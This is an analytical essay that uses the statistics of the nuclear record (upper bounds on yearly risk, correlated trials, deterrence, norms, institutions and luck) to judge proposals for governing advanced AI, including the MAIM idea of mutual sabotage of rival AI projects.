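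Another option is to seek confidence over a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a regulator certifying a new aircraft can begin with confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole life of the fleet. That experience then supports confidence in the next six months. Seventy-one years of deterrence are likewise better evidence about the next decade than about the next century. But a nuclear war might leave no chance to intervene, as regulators can when they ground a fleet after its first crash.

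### The design kept changing

All these calculations treat the 71 years as a test of one system with one fixed risk. Butler and Finelli make the same assumption for software and warn that without it, a tester would have to estimate the risk separately for each point in time, which is harder.

Nuclear deterrence in 1962 was a different system from today's. Washington and Moscow had no hotline, and neither had satellites that could reliably detect a missile launch. Four states had nuclear weapons, compared with nine now, and the superpowers' arsenals were still growing.

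The treaties have changed too. Most recently, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should already have started (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

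On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. China has little reason to accept limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

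A strict assessor would restart the count of years survived whenever the system changed in a way that mattered. The upper bound on the risk then depends on which change they count from.

| Count only the years since | Clean record | 95% upper bound on yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| The start of deterrence, 1955 | 71 years | 4.1% |
| The Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | 63 years | 4.6% |
| The end of the Soviet Union, 1991 | 35 years | 8.2% |
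| The Indian and Pakistani tests, 1998 | 28 years | 10% |
| North Korea's first test, 2006 | 20 years | 14% |
| The end of New START, February 2026 | 10 months | 97% |

The last row is absurd as a guide to belief. The submarines, the hotline and the memory of the Cuban missile crisis all remained when New START expired. Deterrence without limits on arsenals is not new either, since the superpowers had no such limits until 1972. But that earlier period includes the missile crisis, so it offers only modest comfort.

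When conditions change, an assessor can discount the old record instead of discarding it or counting it in full. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) show how in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, using a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 safe winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 safe summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less.

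That exchange rate holds only for their example, but the same reasoning applies to deterrence. Past years count as evidence only to the extent that someone can argue conditions have not worsened since, and few people could claim 90% confidence about that in 2026. In 2023 the National Academies found it unclear whether nuclear risks were rising or falling, and thought that new technology and a shift towards competition among several nuclear powers had made those risks more uncertain.

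A changing system weakens pessimistic forecasts too. Scouras argues that the world changes too fast to trust projections of nuclear risk beyond a decade or so, including those that compound a constant risk until disaster is inevitable. Such changes would also make 1962 a poor guide to how safe or endangered we are now.

### Causes that were present together

Even a much longer record of an unchanged system might not show why it had worked. For most of the nuclear age, the two superpowers feared retaliation, shared a growing norm against nuclear use, and took part in the same treaties and institutions. Suppose one theory holds that fear of retaliation was enough to prevent war, and another that the norm was enough. If both causes were always present, both theories make the absence of war equally probable. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a longer record would not favour either theory.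 This matters to planners because the causes have different implications for AI.

To separate the causes, we need cases where one was present and another was missing. Wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states are the best candidates, because the non-nuclear side cannot retaliate in kind. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists twelve well-documented episodes after 1945 in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. It counts advocating their use in a high-level meeting, or ordering a study of it during a crisis, as contemplation. In eight of the twelve, the opponent had no nuclear weapons. For example, General MacArthur repeatedly asked for authority to use them in Korea, and General Westmoreland ordered a secret study of nuclear options for the siege of Khe Sanh in Vietnam.

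Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of those eight cases, which is evidence that something besides the victim's power to retaliate held leaders back. That something may not have been the norm. The Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam and could have responded on their behalf, and commanders doubted that there were suitable targets. When the United States bombed Japan in 1945, Japan could not retaliate, had no nuclear-armed ally, and could not appeal to an established norm. Too much changed between Hiroshima and Korea for a comparison of the two to isolate one cause.

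Current wars are also weak evidence that a norm prevents nuclear use. Russia has fought Ukraine for almost five years without using nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has nuclear-armed supporters, so deterrence can explain Russia's restraint. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) describes the United States as being in a frozen war of rival blockades with Iran, but the United States has far stronger conventional forces than Iran, which easily explains why it has not used nuclear weapons.

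The effect of treaties is slightly easier to isolate. The superpowers avoided war from 1955 to 1972 with no agreed limits on their arsenals, so limits were not strictly necessary in those years, though they could still have helped. If limits had cut the yearly risk of war from 1% to 0.3%, the chance of seventeen years without war would have risen from 84% to 95%, a difference too small to detect from one history.

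### More than one trial

Defenders of the nuclear record can reply that it contains many tests, because several pairs of rivals have had nuclear weapons and have been through many crises without using them.

Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its independent trials, and we began with no view about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That chance is two in three if we count the nuclear age as one success, and six in seven if we count it as five, one for each of five rival pairs. They consider even these results optimistic, because the next case is rarely as similar to the earlier ones as the rule assumes.

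Counting each pair of nuclear rivals separately helps a planner who wants to know how risky one rivalry is, but it doesn't lower the bound for the world. Five such pairs are the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia from 1955, the United States and China from 1964, the Soviet Union and China from 1964 to 1989, and India with Pakistan and with China from 1998. Together they make about 214 years of nuclear rivalry, which lowers the upper bound to about 1.4% a year for each pair. On average about three of these pairs existed at a time, so the bound for the world is still about 4% a year.

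The most recent test was the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. In April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, and India struck Pakistani air bases, before a ceasefire on 10 May.

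The 2025 fighting shows that two nuclear-armed states can attack each other's territory and still stop, but nuclear weapons did not prevent the attacks. We can estimate how much this evidence adds by using the average chance of war for each of Chatham House's thirteen close calls, which is about 0.5% under the design verdict and 11% under the luck verdict. If the 2025 fighting was similarly dangerous, a peaceful end had about a 99.5% chance under design and 89% under luck, so it favours design by only about 1.1 to 1. The running example's odds already include this evidence.

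The India-Pakistan case is more useful for separating the causes of restraint. The two countries have never agreed to limit their arsenals, so a treaty like New START cannot explain their restraint, but outside pressure might. American officials pressed both governments to de-escalate in 2025, as they had in the crises of 1999 and 2002, although India denies that American mediation produced the 2025 ceasefire. If American diplomacy helped end all three crises, they were partly tests of the same safeguard.

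Bennett's twelve episodes overlap even more. American leaders took part in eleven of them, about half took place under Eisenhower or Kennedy, and all twelve had happened by 1973. The peaceful outcomes may therefore reflect the habits of a few people in one government.

A small amount of dependence can do a great deal of damage to the argument. Let *q* be the chance that an episode like these ends in nuclear use. If the twelve were independent, the chance of no use in any of them would be (1 − *q*)^12, and the 95% upper bound on *q* is 22%. Now suppose there is a probability *c* that one shared condition, such as the caution of American presidents, decided all twelve together. The chance of twelve peaceful outcomes becomes

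*c*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)^12

| Chance that the twelve episodes shared one fate | 95% upper bound on nuclear use per episode |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 95% |

If there is a one in ten chance that the trials share a common cause, the bound more than doubles. If they certainly share one, twelve trials provide only as much evidence as one.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find an even stronger effect in software. If an assessor suspects that successes tend to come in runs, a long enough clean record can reduce their worst-case confidence, because it starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that failures went unnoticed. This never happens if the system might be perfect, but few people would make that claim for nuclear deterrence.

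A weaker form of the reply still holds. It is strongest where the trials have least in common, so a crisis between India and Pakistan should count for more than another decision in Washington, and even more if no outside power helped to end it.

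## What follows from crediting deterrence, norms, institutions or luck

We cannot tell from a single history what caused nuclear restraint, but someone designing an AI regime still has to choose what to copy. Deterrence, norms, institutions and luck each worked differently, if they worked at all, and each needed conditions that an AI regime may or may not provide.

### Deterrence

The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if enough weapons would survive a first strike. Schelling (1960) explained why in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. If a surprise attack could destroy a country's missiles on the ground, its leaders must launch them as soon as they see a warning. Their rivals know this and have a reason to launch even earlier. If enough missiles would survive, both sides can wait to find out whether the warning is real.

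Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, concluded that accidents do not cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to start one. He therefore distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock might cause more crashes but make accidental war less likely, because a country with bombers safely airborne has less need to react to an ambiguous signal.

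Deterrence also requires a known attacker. Radar and satellites can show where a missile came from, but the victim of a bomb hidden in a ship might not know whom to retaliate against. Finally, rivals must know about each other's capabilities. The Soviet battlefield weapons in Cuba could not deter an American invasion in 1962 while Kennedy's advisers did not know about them. The Soviet Union later built a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation, often called Dead Hand, and kept that secret too.

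The best evidence for deterrence is the absence of war between great powers since 1945. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) gives an average of about two such wars per century in the modern era and notes that the gap since 1945 could be chance. At that rate, the probability of 81 years without one is about 20%. The gap is therefore at most five times as likely if something changed in 1945 as if nothing did, and the ratio is lower if the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea counts as a great-power war. Even if something did change, the gap does not show that nuclear weapons were the cause.

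The main evidence against crediting deterrence is that countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them. Tannenwald's 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* lists China's attack on American forces in Korea, North Vietnam's on American forces in Vietnam, Argentina's on the British in the Falklands in 1982, and Iraq's on American forces and Israel in 1991. The attackers either did not expect a nuclear reply or thought the risk worth taking. These attacks show that deterrence covers less than its supporters sometimes claim. But none of them came close to destroying a nuclear state, so they don't show whether deterrence protects a state's survival.

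If deterrence deserves credit for nuclear survival, an AI regime should ensure that a state can wait and still be able to respond later. A designer could test this by asking what would happen if one government wrongly concluded that a rival was about to complete a dominant AI system. If that government would have to act within days or lose the ability to act, the regime is prone to accidental conflict in Schelling's sense. MAIM, which threatens sabotage instead of retaliation, has to pass the same test.

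### Norms

A norm can restrain a leader who has no retaliation to fear, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the best-known case that one did. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, which Tannenwald distinguishes from non-use itself. Otherwise, non-use would count as evidence of the taboo that is meant to explain it.

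Evidence for such a belief includes a change in what officials thought was normal. In the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrongly predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the change to a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons, which stigmatised the bomb while the American government resisted. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only from the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form. This order of events is hard to explain if the taboo was merely a rule that suited the powerful.

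Tannenwald's 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo* allows that luck played some part in the non-use of nuclear weapons, but calls the deterrence explanation either wrong or incomplete. The Soviet Union, for example, accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none.

Survey experiments have cast doubt on how strong the taboo is. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a laboratory where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory. That share rose to about two-fifths when the conventional strike's chance was 70%, and to about half when it was 45%. People who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly for fear of setting a precedent that other states might follow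 against the United States or its allies.

Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans to consider a war with Iran that resembled Truman's dilemma in 1945. More than half preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to an invasion expected to kill many American troops, and almost 60% would have approved of such a strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans using versions of the same scenario. As the projected number of American military deaths rose, people who had opposed nuclear use became more willing to accept it.

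Other surveys seem to show strong support for the nuclear taboo. In one by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said that it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. Charli Carpenter, the lab's director, says in a UMass Amherst news release that the taboo may be getting stronger. This is compatible with the experiments, because the lab asked about a general rule, while in the experiments keeping the rule meant accepting a loss. Many people may sincerely hold a norm and still abandon it when the loss is large enough.

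The experiments are only limited evidence against Tannenwald's account. Presidents and generals decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports that Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found substantial differences between elites and the public in their support for nuclear strikes. A survey from 2013 also cannot show what Eisenhower believed. But Tannenwald's account gives public pressure an important role, and a public that would accept a useful nuclear strike would put less pressure on its leaders. The fear of setting a precedent is a separate restraint that might hold even among people who feel no moral aversion.

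Some evidence suggests that nuclear threats do not quickly weaken the norm against nuclear use. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* (2025) describes an experiment in which Russian public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite years of threats from Moscow.

The nuclear norm had a clear line between nuclear and other weapons, although Tannenwald stresses that activists and diplomats had to establish that line and then protect it as smaller bombs appeared. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also showed everyone what crossing it would mean. Someone designing an AI regime who credits norms for nuclear survival should therefore look for a line that outsiders can recognise, and try to establish it before anyone gains much by crossing it. The survey experiments suggest that a norm is weakest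 when breaking it would bring the largest advantage, so the regime should also reduce that advantage.

### Institutions

Institutions may have prevented nuclear war in several ways. Non-proliferation agreements limit how many states could start one. Inspections make cheating slower and riskier, arms control makes rival arsenals more predictable, and hotlines let leaders check whether their fears are justified before acting. *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2018) describes non-proliferation as the most highly institutionalised part of the nuclear order.

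It also has the best evidence, because informed people made predictions that proved wrong. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and after India's first test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow (Carl Robichaud, Asterisk, 2023). Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since then, and South Africa dismantled its own. The nine nuclear states today form 36 possible pairs of adversaries, while 25 states would form 300.

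Robichaud thinks the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was at first "more signal than barrier". After India's test, exporting countries agreed on which nuclear goods required inspections, and the United States reassured allies that it would protect them if they did not build their own bombs. Sanctions and the threat of military force made cheating riskier. These measures depended on inspectors being able to track the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires, which only specialised plants can produce. They also depended on Washington and Moscow both wanting to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which they did.

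Another possible reason the predictions failed is that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and did not want a bomb. Robichaud accepts that this is why so few have one, though the treaty and its supporting measures affected the calculation. Inspectors also missed secret activities in Iraq, North Korea and Romania, and Robichaud expects a careful, patient cheater to succeed. *Notes on Atomic Obsession*, a summary of a sceptical 2009 book by the political scientist John Mueller, goes further and reports that security treaties may have contributed little or even done harm.

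Keeping the number of nuclear states low does not explain why the existing ones did not use their weapons. The superpowers got through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 before most of these institutions existed. Tannenwald noted in a 2022 Foreign Policy article that the superpowers pursued arms control after that scare. Institutions therefore cannot explain how the world survived its most dangerous month, although they may help to explain why no equally dangerous one has followed.

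Two years before the crisis, Schelling described part of what was missing. After an accident, he wrote, a government needs a way to tell its rival that it knows the event was an accident and is not preparing to attack. If both sides have already gone on high alert, whichever relaxes first is exposed. He therefore suggested planning ahead for "synchronized relaxation", in which both sides stand down on an agreed schedule, perhaps with observers to confirm it. The hotline of 1963 provided a way to send the message Schelling described. Nobody can show how many wars it prevented, but in a survey by Williams and colleagues, specialists and forecasters both expected a wider crisis communication network to reduce risk more than any other policy included.

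A designer who credits institutions should look for an input to AI that is hard to make and hard to hide. Robichaud suggests computing power, though inspectors would struggle to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. The designer should also set up crisis channels and plans for standing down before the first scare. In Robichaud's history, nuclear controls took three decades and several shocks to mature, which is some reason not to reject an AI regime just because its first rules are weak. That reasoning assumes that the shocks are survivable and leave time to respond.

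### Luck

Luck could have prevented nuclear war through one person's refusal to act, or through the timing of events that nobody controlled. Both seem to have played a part on 27 October 1962. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. US Navy crews also dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Crew members of the submarine later said that the exhausted captain considered firing it and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him.

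It is uncertain how much depended on Arkhipov, or on Petrov in 1983. The timing of the three incidents is less disputed. The two U-2 flights and the hunt for the submarine were routine Cold War activities that became so dangerous because they took place during a crisis.

We can credit both luck and skill for nuclear survival. Rendall compares deterrence to an airline flight. We credit a safe landing to the pilot, the engineers and the safety procedures, but planes sometimes crash, so every safe landing also depends a little on luck. Rendall adds that deterrence benefits people now and leaves much of the expected harm to later generations, so each generation has a reason to put off replacing it.

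Nobody can build luck into a regime, but a designer can make the regime depend on it less. If crises strike at random, the expected number of catastrophes is

crises per year × chance that each ends in catastrophe × years of exposure

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI regime faces an average of one crisis every ten years, that each crisis has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the regime has to last forty years. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 × 0.05 × 40, or 0.2, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 82%. Halving the frequency of crises, the risk per crisis and the length of the regime reduces the expected number to 0.025 and raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 97.5%.

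If luck kept the nuclear peace, planners should aim for fewer crises, more time to decide during each one, and an earlier end to the period of exposure. More time matters partly because it gives someone like Arkhipov a chance to object. Planners can adopt these measures without knowing what kept the nuclear peace. The luck explanation is hard to test, though, because people can attribute any good outcome to luck. The best check is to count the independent barriers that still stood between each close call and nuclear war.

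### When the risk is part of the design

If two states can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat over anything less than survival would be suicidal, so a rival has little reason to believe the threat. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Any serious fight between the two states might become a nuclear war through an accident or a misunderstanding, even if neither side chooses one, and that possibility is enough to discourage the fight.

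Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, turns this idea into a formal model:

1. A defender chooses how strong its conventional forces will be.
2. A challenger decides whether to try to take something the defender holds, such as a piece of territory.
3. If the challenger tries, the defender either gives way or fights.

A war can end in a conventional victory for either side or in a nuclear exchange that neither intended. Let *p* be the defender's chance of winning a conventional victory, *n* the rate at which wars turn nuclear, and *α* a constant that sets how fast they end conventionally. The chance that a war turns nuclear is then

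*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

If *α* is 1 and *n* is 0.1, an evenly matched war has about a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the chance of nuclear use falls to 0.9%. Evenly matched wars last longer, so there is more time for something to go wrong.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the risk deters. Suppose the territory is worth 1 to the challenger and 2 to the defender, and that each has an even chance of winning. Fighting costs each side 0.25, and a nuclear exchange would cost each 100. If *q* is the chance that the war turns nuclear, the expected values of fighting are:

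- for the challenger, (1 − *q*) × 0.5 − 0.25 − 100*q*
- for the defender, (1 − *q*) × 1 − 0.25 − 100*q*

With no nuclear risk, the challenger expects to gain 0.25 and attacks. Once the risk, *q*, passes about 0.25%, the challenger expects to lose and stays out. But if *q* passes about 0.74%, the defender would rather give way than fight, and the challenger, knowing this, takes the territory, so deterrence works only between those two values.

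In a system like this, design and luck are parts of the same mechanism. The design deters an attack because a war could end in a catastrophe that nobody chose. If that risk fell to zero, the challenger would attack. If the challenger attacks by mistake and the war stays conventional, both sides have been lucky, even though the threat was as strong as it needed to be. So a historian who credits deterrence and one who credits luck may both be describing the same events correctly.

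The yearly risk of nuclear war depends on both how often states fight and how likely each conflict is to turn nuclear (*q*). If *q* doubled from 0.3% to 0.6% but conflicts fell from one every ten years to one every forty, the yearly risk would halve, from 0.03% to 0.015%. In the model, a change that makes each conflict more dangerous can therefore make the world safer. But the model assumes that everyone knows all the values, whereas real leaders do not know where the limits lie. Schram also finds that greater nuclear instability can cause deterrence to fail more often.

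Schram argues that the model explains some behaviour that theories of nuclear restraint do not. The Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 quickly and with great force, and India acted decisively in Kashmir in 2019. In both cases, a short conflict left less time for escalation. These examples fit the model, but both governments could have had other reasons for acting fast.

Schram's argument conflicts with the advice to reduce the role of luck less than it may seem to, because the effect of a risk depends on when it arises. A risk that grows only when someone starts a fight gives everyone a reason not to start one. The faulty chip of June 1980 created a risk when no fight was under way, and no Soviet decision could have avoided it, so it deterred nobody. Schelling could therefore consistently want forces that could safely wait out a false alarm and also think that the danger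 of losing control in a confrontation would keep rivals out of one.

Someone designing an AI regime could apply the same test to every hazard in it. A hazard that rivals can avoid by keeping to the rules may help to hold the regime together, but the designer should remove any that they can't avoid this way. Even an avoidable hazard helps only if the people who decide whether to break the rules know about the risk and would suffer the consequences. Because some risk always remains, relying on such hazards suits an interim arrangement with a foreseeable end better than a permanent one.

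### Trusting a mechanism and trusting people

Seventy-one years without a nuclear war could raise our confidence in a particular mechanism, such as retaliation, or in people's ability to handle dangerous technology in general. Confidence in a mechanism supports an AI regime only if the conditions the mechanism depends on also hold for AI, while confidence in people's general ability could apply to AI directly.

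Buck Shlegeris (2020) set out the disagreement over the second update in *How good is humanity at coordination?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Shlegeris concludes from the near misses and reckless policies of the nuclear age that humans probably cannot be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. An imagined opponent replies that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and that this is the best possible outcome. Shlegeris noticed that people who took the first view tended to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80%, while those who took the opponent's view tended to say 1 to 10%.

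The two sides compare the bets they would have made in 1945. Shlegeris admits that he would have lost a bet on whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in the next fifty years, since he might have given only a 30% chance that no one would. But he thinks he would have won most bets about conduct, such as whether a state would build a doomsday machine. He might have given various reckless acts a 30% chance each, where his opponents would have said 5%.

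Bayes' rule shows why Shlegeris thinks the evidence favours him overall. If an optimist had given 95% to no nuclear use, that outcome was about 3.2 times as likely on the optimist's view as on Shlegeris's. Each reckless act was six times as likely on Shlegeris's view, so a single one more than offsets the outcome. However, the acts are evidence that people behave recklessly, while an AI planner needs to know how often reckless behaviour ends in catastrophe. Someone who correctly predicted the recklessness could still greatly overestimate how often it ends that way.

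Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who mostly agrees with the opponent, makes this point in the first reply. Shah infers from the absence of really bad failures that some "filter" probably makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. Shah would lose some confidence in the filter if COVID-19 turned out to be a biosecurity failure.

The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't help a designer much, because nobody can deliberately build a filter that nobody has identified, or check whether AI has one. If the filter was the fear of retaliation or the scarcity of plutonium, AI may not have it at all.

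Crediting nuclear survival to a mechanism such as deterrence also makes it weaker evidence of general human competence, so a planner who uses the record as full support for both is counting it twice. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that retaliation works and, independently, a 50% chance that people are good at coordinating. As under the two verdicts in the running example, the chance of surviving 71 years was 93% if at least one of these is true and 24% if neither is. Survival then raises the probability that people are good at coordinating from 50% to about 61%. If we later learn that retaliation works, that probability falls back to 50%, because retaliation already explains the survival.

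Evidence about general competence should therefore come from many dangers, including those that people handled badly. Examples include the July crisis of 1914 and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and Shlegeris adds climate change and the response to COVID-19. His opponent replies that people might do better when the stakes are higher, but the nuclear record cannot establish that, because both sides are trying to explain its good outcome.

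The people now making decisions about AI may be better evidence of how hard it is to coordinate on AI than an average over human history. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common belief that coordinating to avoid building more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. Grace notes that four of the people who appear to be giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. A planner can ask what prevents those few people from agreeing and whether a regime could remove the obstacle.

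The table pairs each explanation with its advice for AI and with a discovery that should make a planner trust that advice less.

| What kept the peace | Conditions it needs | Recommendation for an AI regime | Finding that would undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Forces that survive a first strike, attackers the victim can identify, and capabilities rivals can see | Make sure that a state that waits can still respond | Leaders in past crises gave little thought to retaliation |
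| Fear of losing control | A risk that both sides understand, would suffer from, and can avoid by not starting a fight | Tie danger to breaking the rules and remove it everywhere else | Leaders who backed down were not worried about unintended escalation |
| Norms | A clear line, harm that people have seen, and leaders who would pay a price for crossing the line | Establish a recognisable line early and reduce the gain from crossing it | Leaders rejected nuclear use only because it would not have worked or would have brought retaliation |
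| Institutions | An input that inspectors can track, rivals with a shared interest, and a way to punish cheating | Control inputs that are hard to hide, and prepare crisis channels and stand-down plans | States without the bomb never wanted one, and crises would have ended the same way without hotlines or treaties |
| Luck | Few enough crises, and people with the time and freedom to refuse | Have fewer crises, allow more time to decide, and shorten the period of exposure | Several independent barriers still stood behind every serious close call |
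| General human competence | Good results across many different dangers | Rely more on people to adapt as problems appear | A full list of comparable dangers shows frequent failures |

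## Judging AI deterrence by the nuclear record

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

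Critics soon tested MAIM against the conditions that made MAD work. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call most of these tests unhelpful because they base their case for MAIM on features of AI. But the nuclear record is still the longest experience of great powers restraining each other with catastrophic threats, so planners need to know which parts of it apply to AI.

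### How MAIM would work

The proposal concerns *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly all mental tasks. A state with sole control of such a system might develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals and allies would all be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they think the state could control the system.

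The main trigger for a response is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the most plausible route to AI dominance, because a small lead could quickly become a very large one. A state that saw a rival attempting an intelligence recursion would respond with sabotage. Its options escalate from covert interference to open attacks on AI facilities and then to wider hostilities. If every capable state expects such a response, none has much to gain from racing, so all hold back.

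Hendrycks and Khoja think that states already have the means to do this. The most advanced projects need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. In 2025 most AI companies had weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To make the arrangement stable, they recommend that states:

- discuss which AI projects they would treat as threats, and keep revising the answer
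- make the ladder of responses clear, so that small ones come before large ones
- avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation
- open their projects to inspection and other checks

Asking states to leave their own AI projects exposed has a nuclear precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, which left each side open to retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

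MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and a recommendation that they do it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and breaks the prediction into three steps. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads in AI and China responds:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
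2. China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months: 60%.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the whole prediction comes true. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down. A planner should give the second outcome as much attention as the first, because a war is most likely to start there.

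### Five differences from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear red line, visible attacks and reliable retaliation. They find four missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features are irrelevant. They argue that a state practising MAIM does not need to retaliate because it acts before its rival succeeds, and that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

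That answer removes some of the objections, but it also removes much of the support that MAIM could draw from nuclear history.

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Does nuclear history support MAIM? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes an attack afterwards | Stops a project before it succeeds | Mostly opposes it: no great power is known to have attacked another's nuclear programme in peacetime |
| Responds to nuclear use, which everyone can see | Responds when a rival crosses a disputed threshold | Mixed: vague threats may have deterred some attacks, but officials have doubted even clear evidence |
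| Relies on retaliation that survives a first strike | Relies on acting before it is too late | Opposes it: leaders could afford to wait because they could still respond later |
| Involves a few governments | Involves governments and private companies | Silent: no company has controlled nuclear weapons |
| Changed over decades | Might have to adapt within months | Silent: nuclear technology never changed that fast |

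**Prevention.** Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND and one of MAIM's main critics, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, because the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

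Attempts to stop other countries from getting the bomb are a closer precedent than MAD. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. All three targets were weaker states without nuclear weapons. But the United States let two major rivals get the bomb. It did not attack the Soviet programme before 1949, while it alone had nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered ways to stop China's programme, but China tested its first weapon in 1964 without interference.

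Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a nuclear rival was tolerable and a superintelligent one would not be. They may be right, and two cases are not many, but they count against the claim that states will not sit by. Another warning is that Iraq responded to the 1981 strike by expanding a secret weapons programme, which inspectors did not uncover until after the Gulf War of 1991. If sabotage likewise drives AI projects into hiding, it will destroy the visibility that MAIM depends on.

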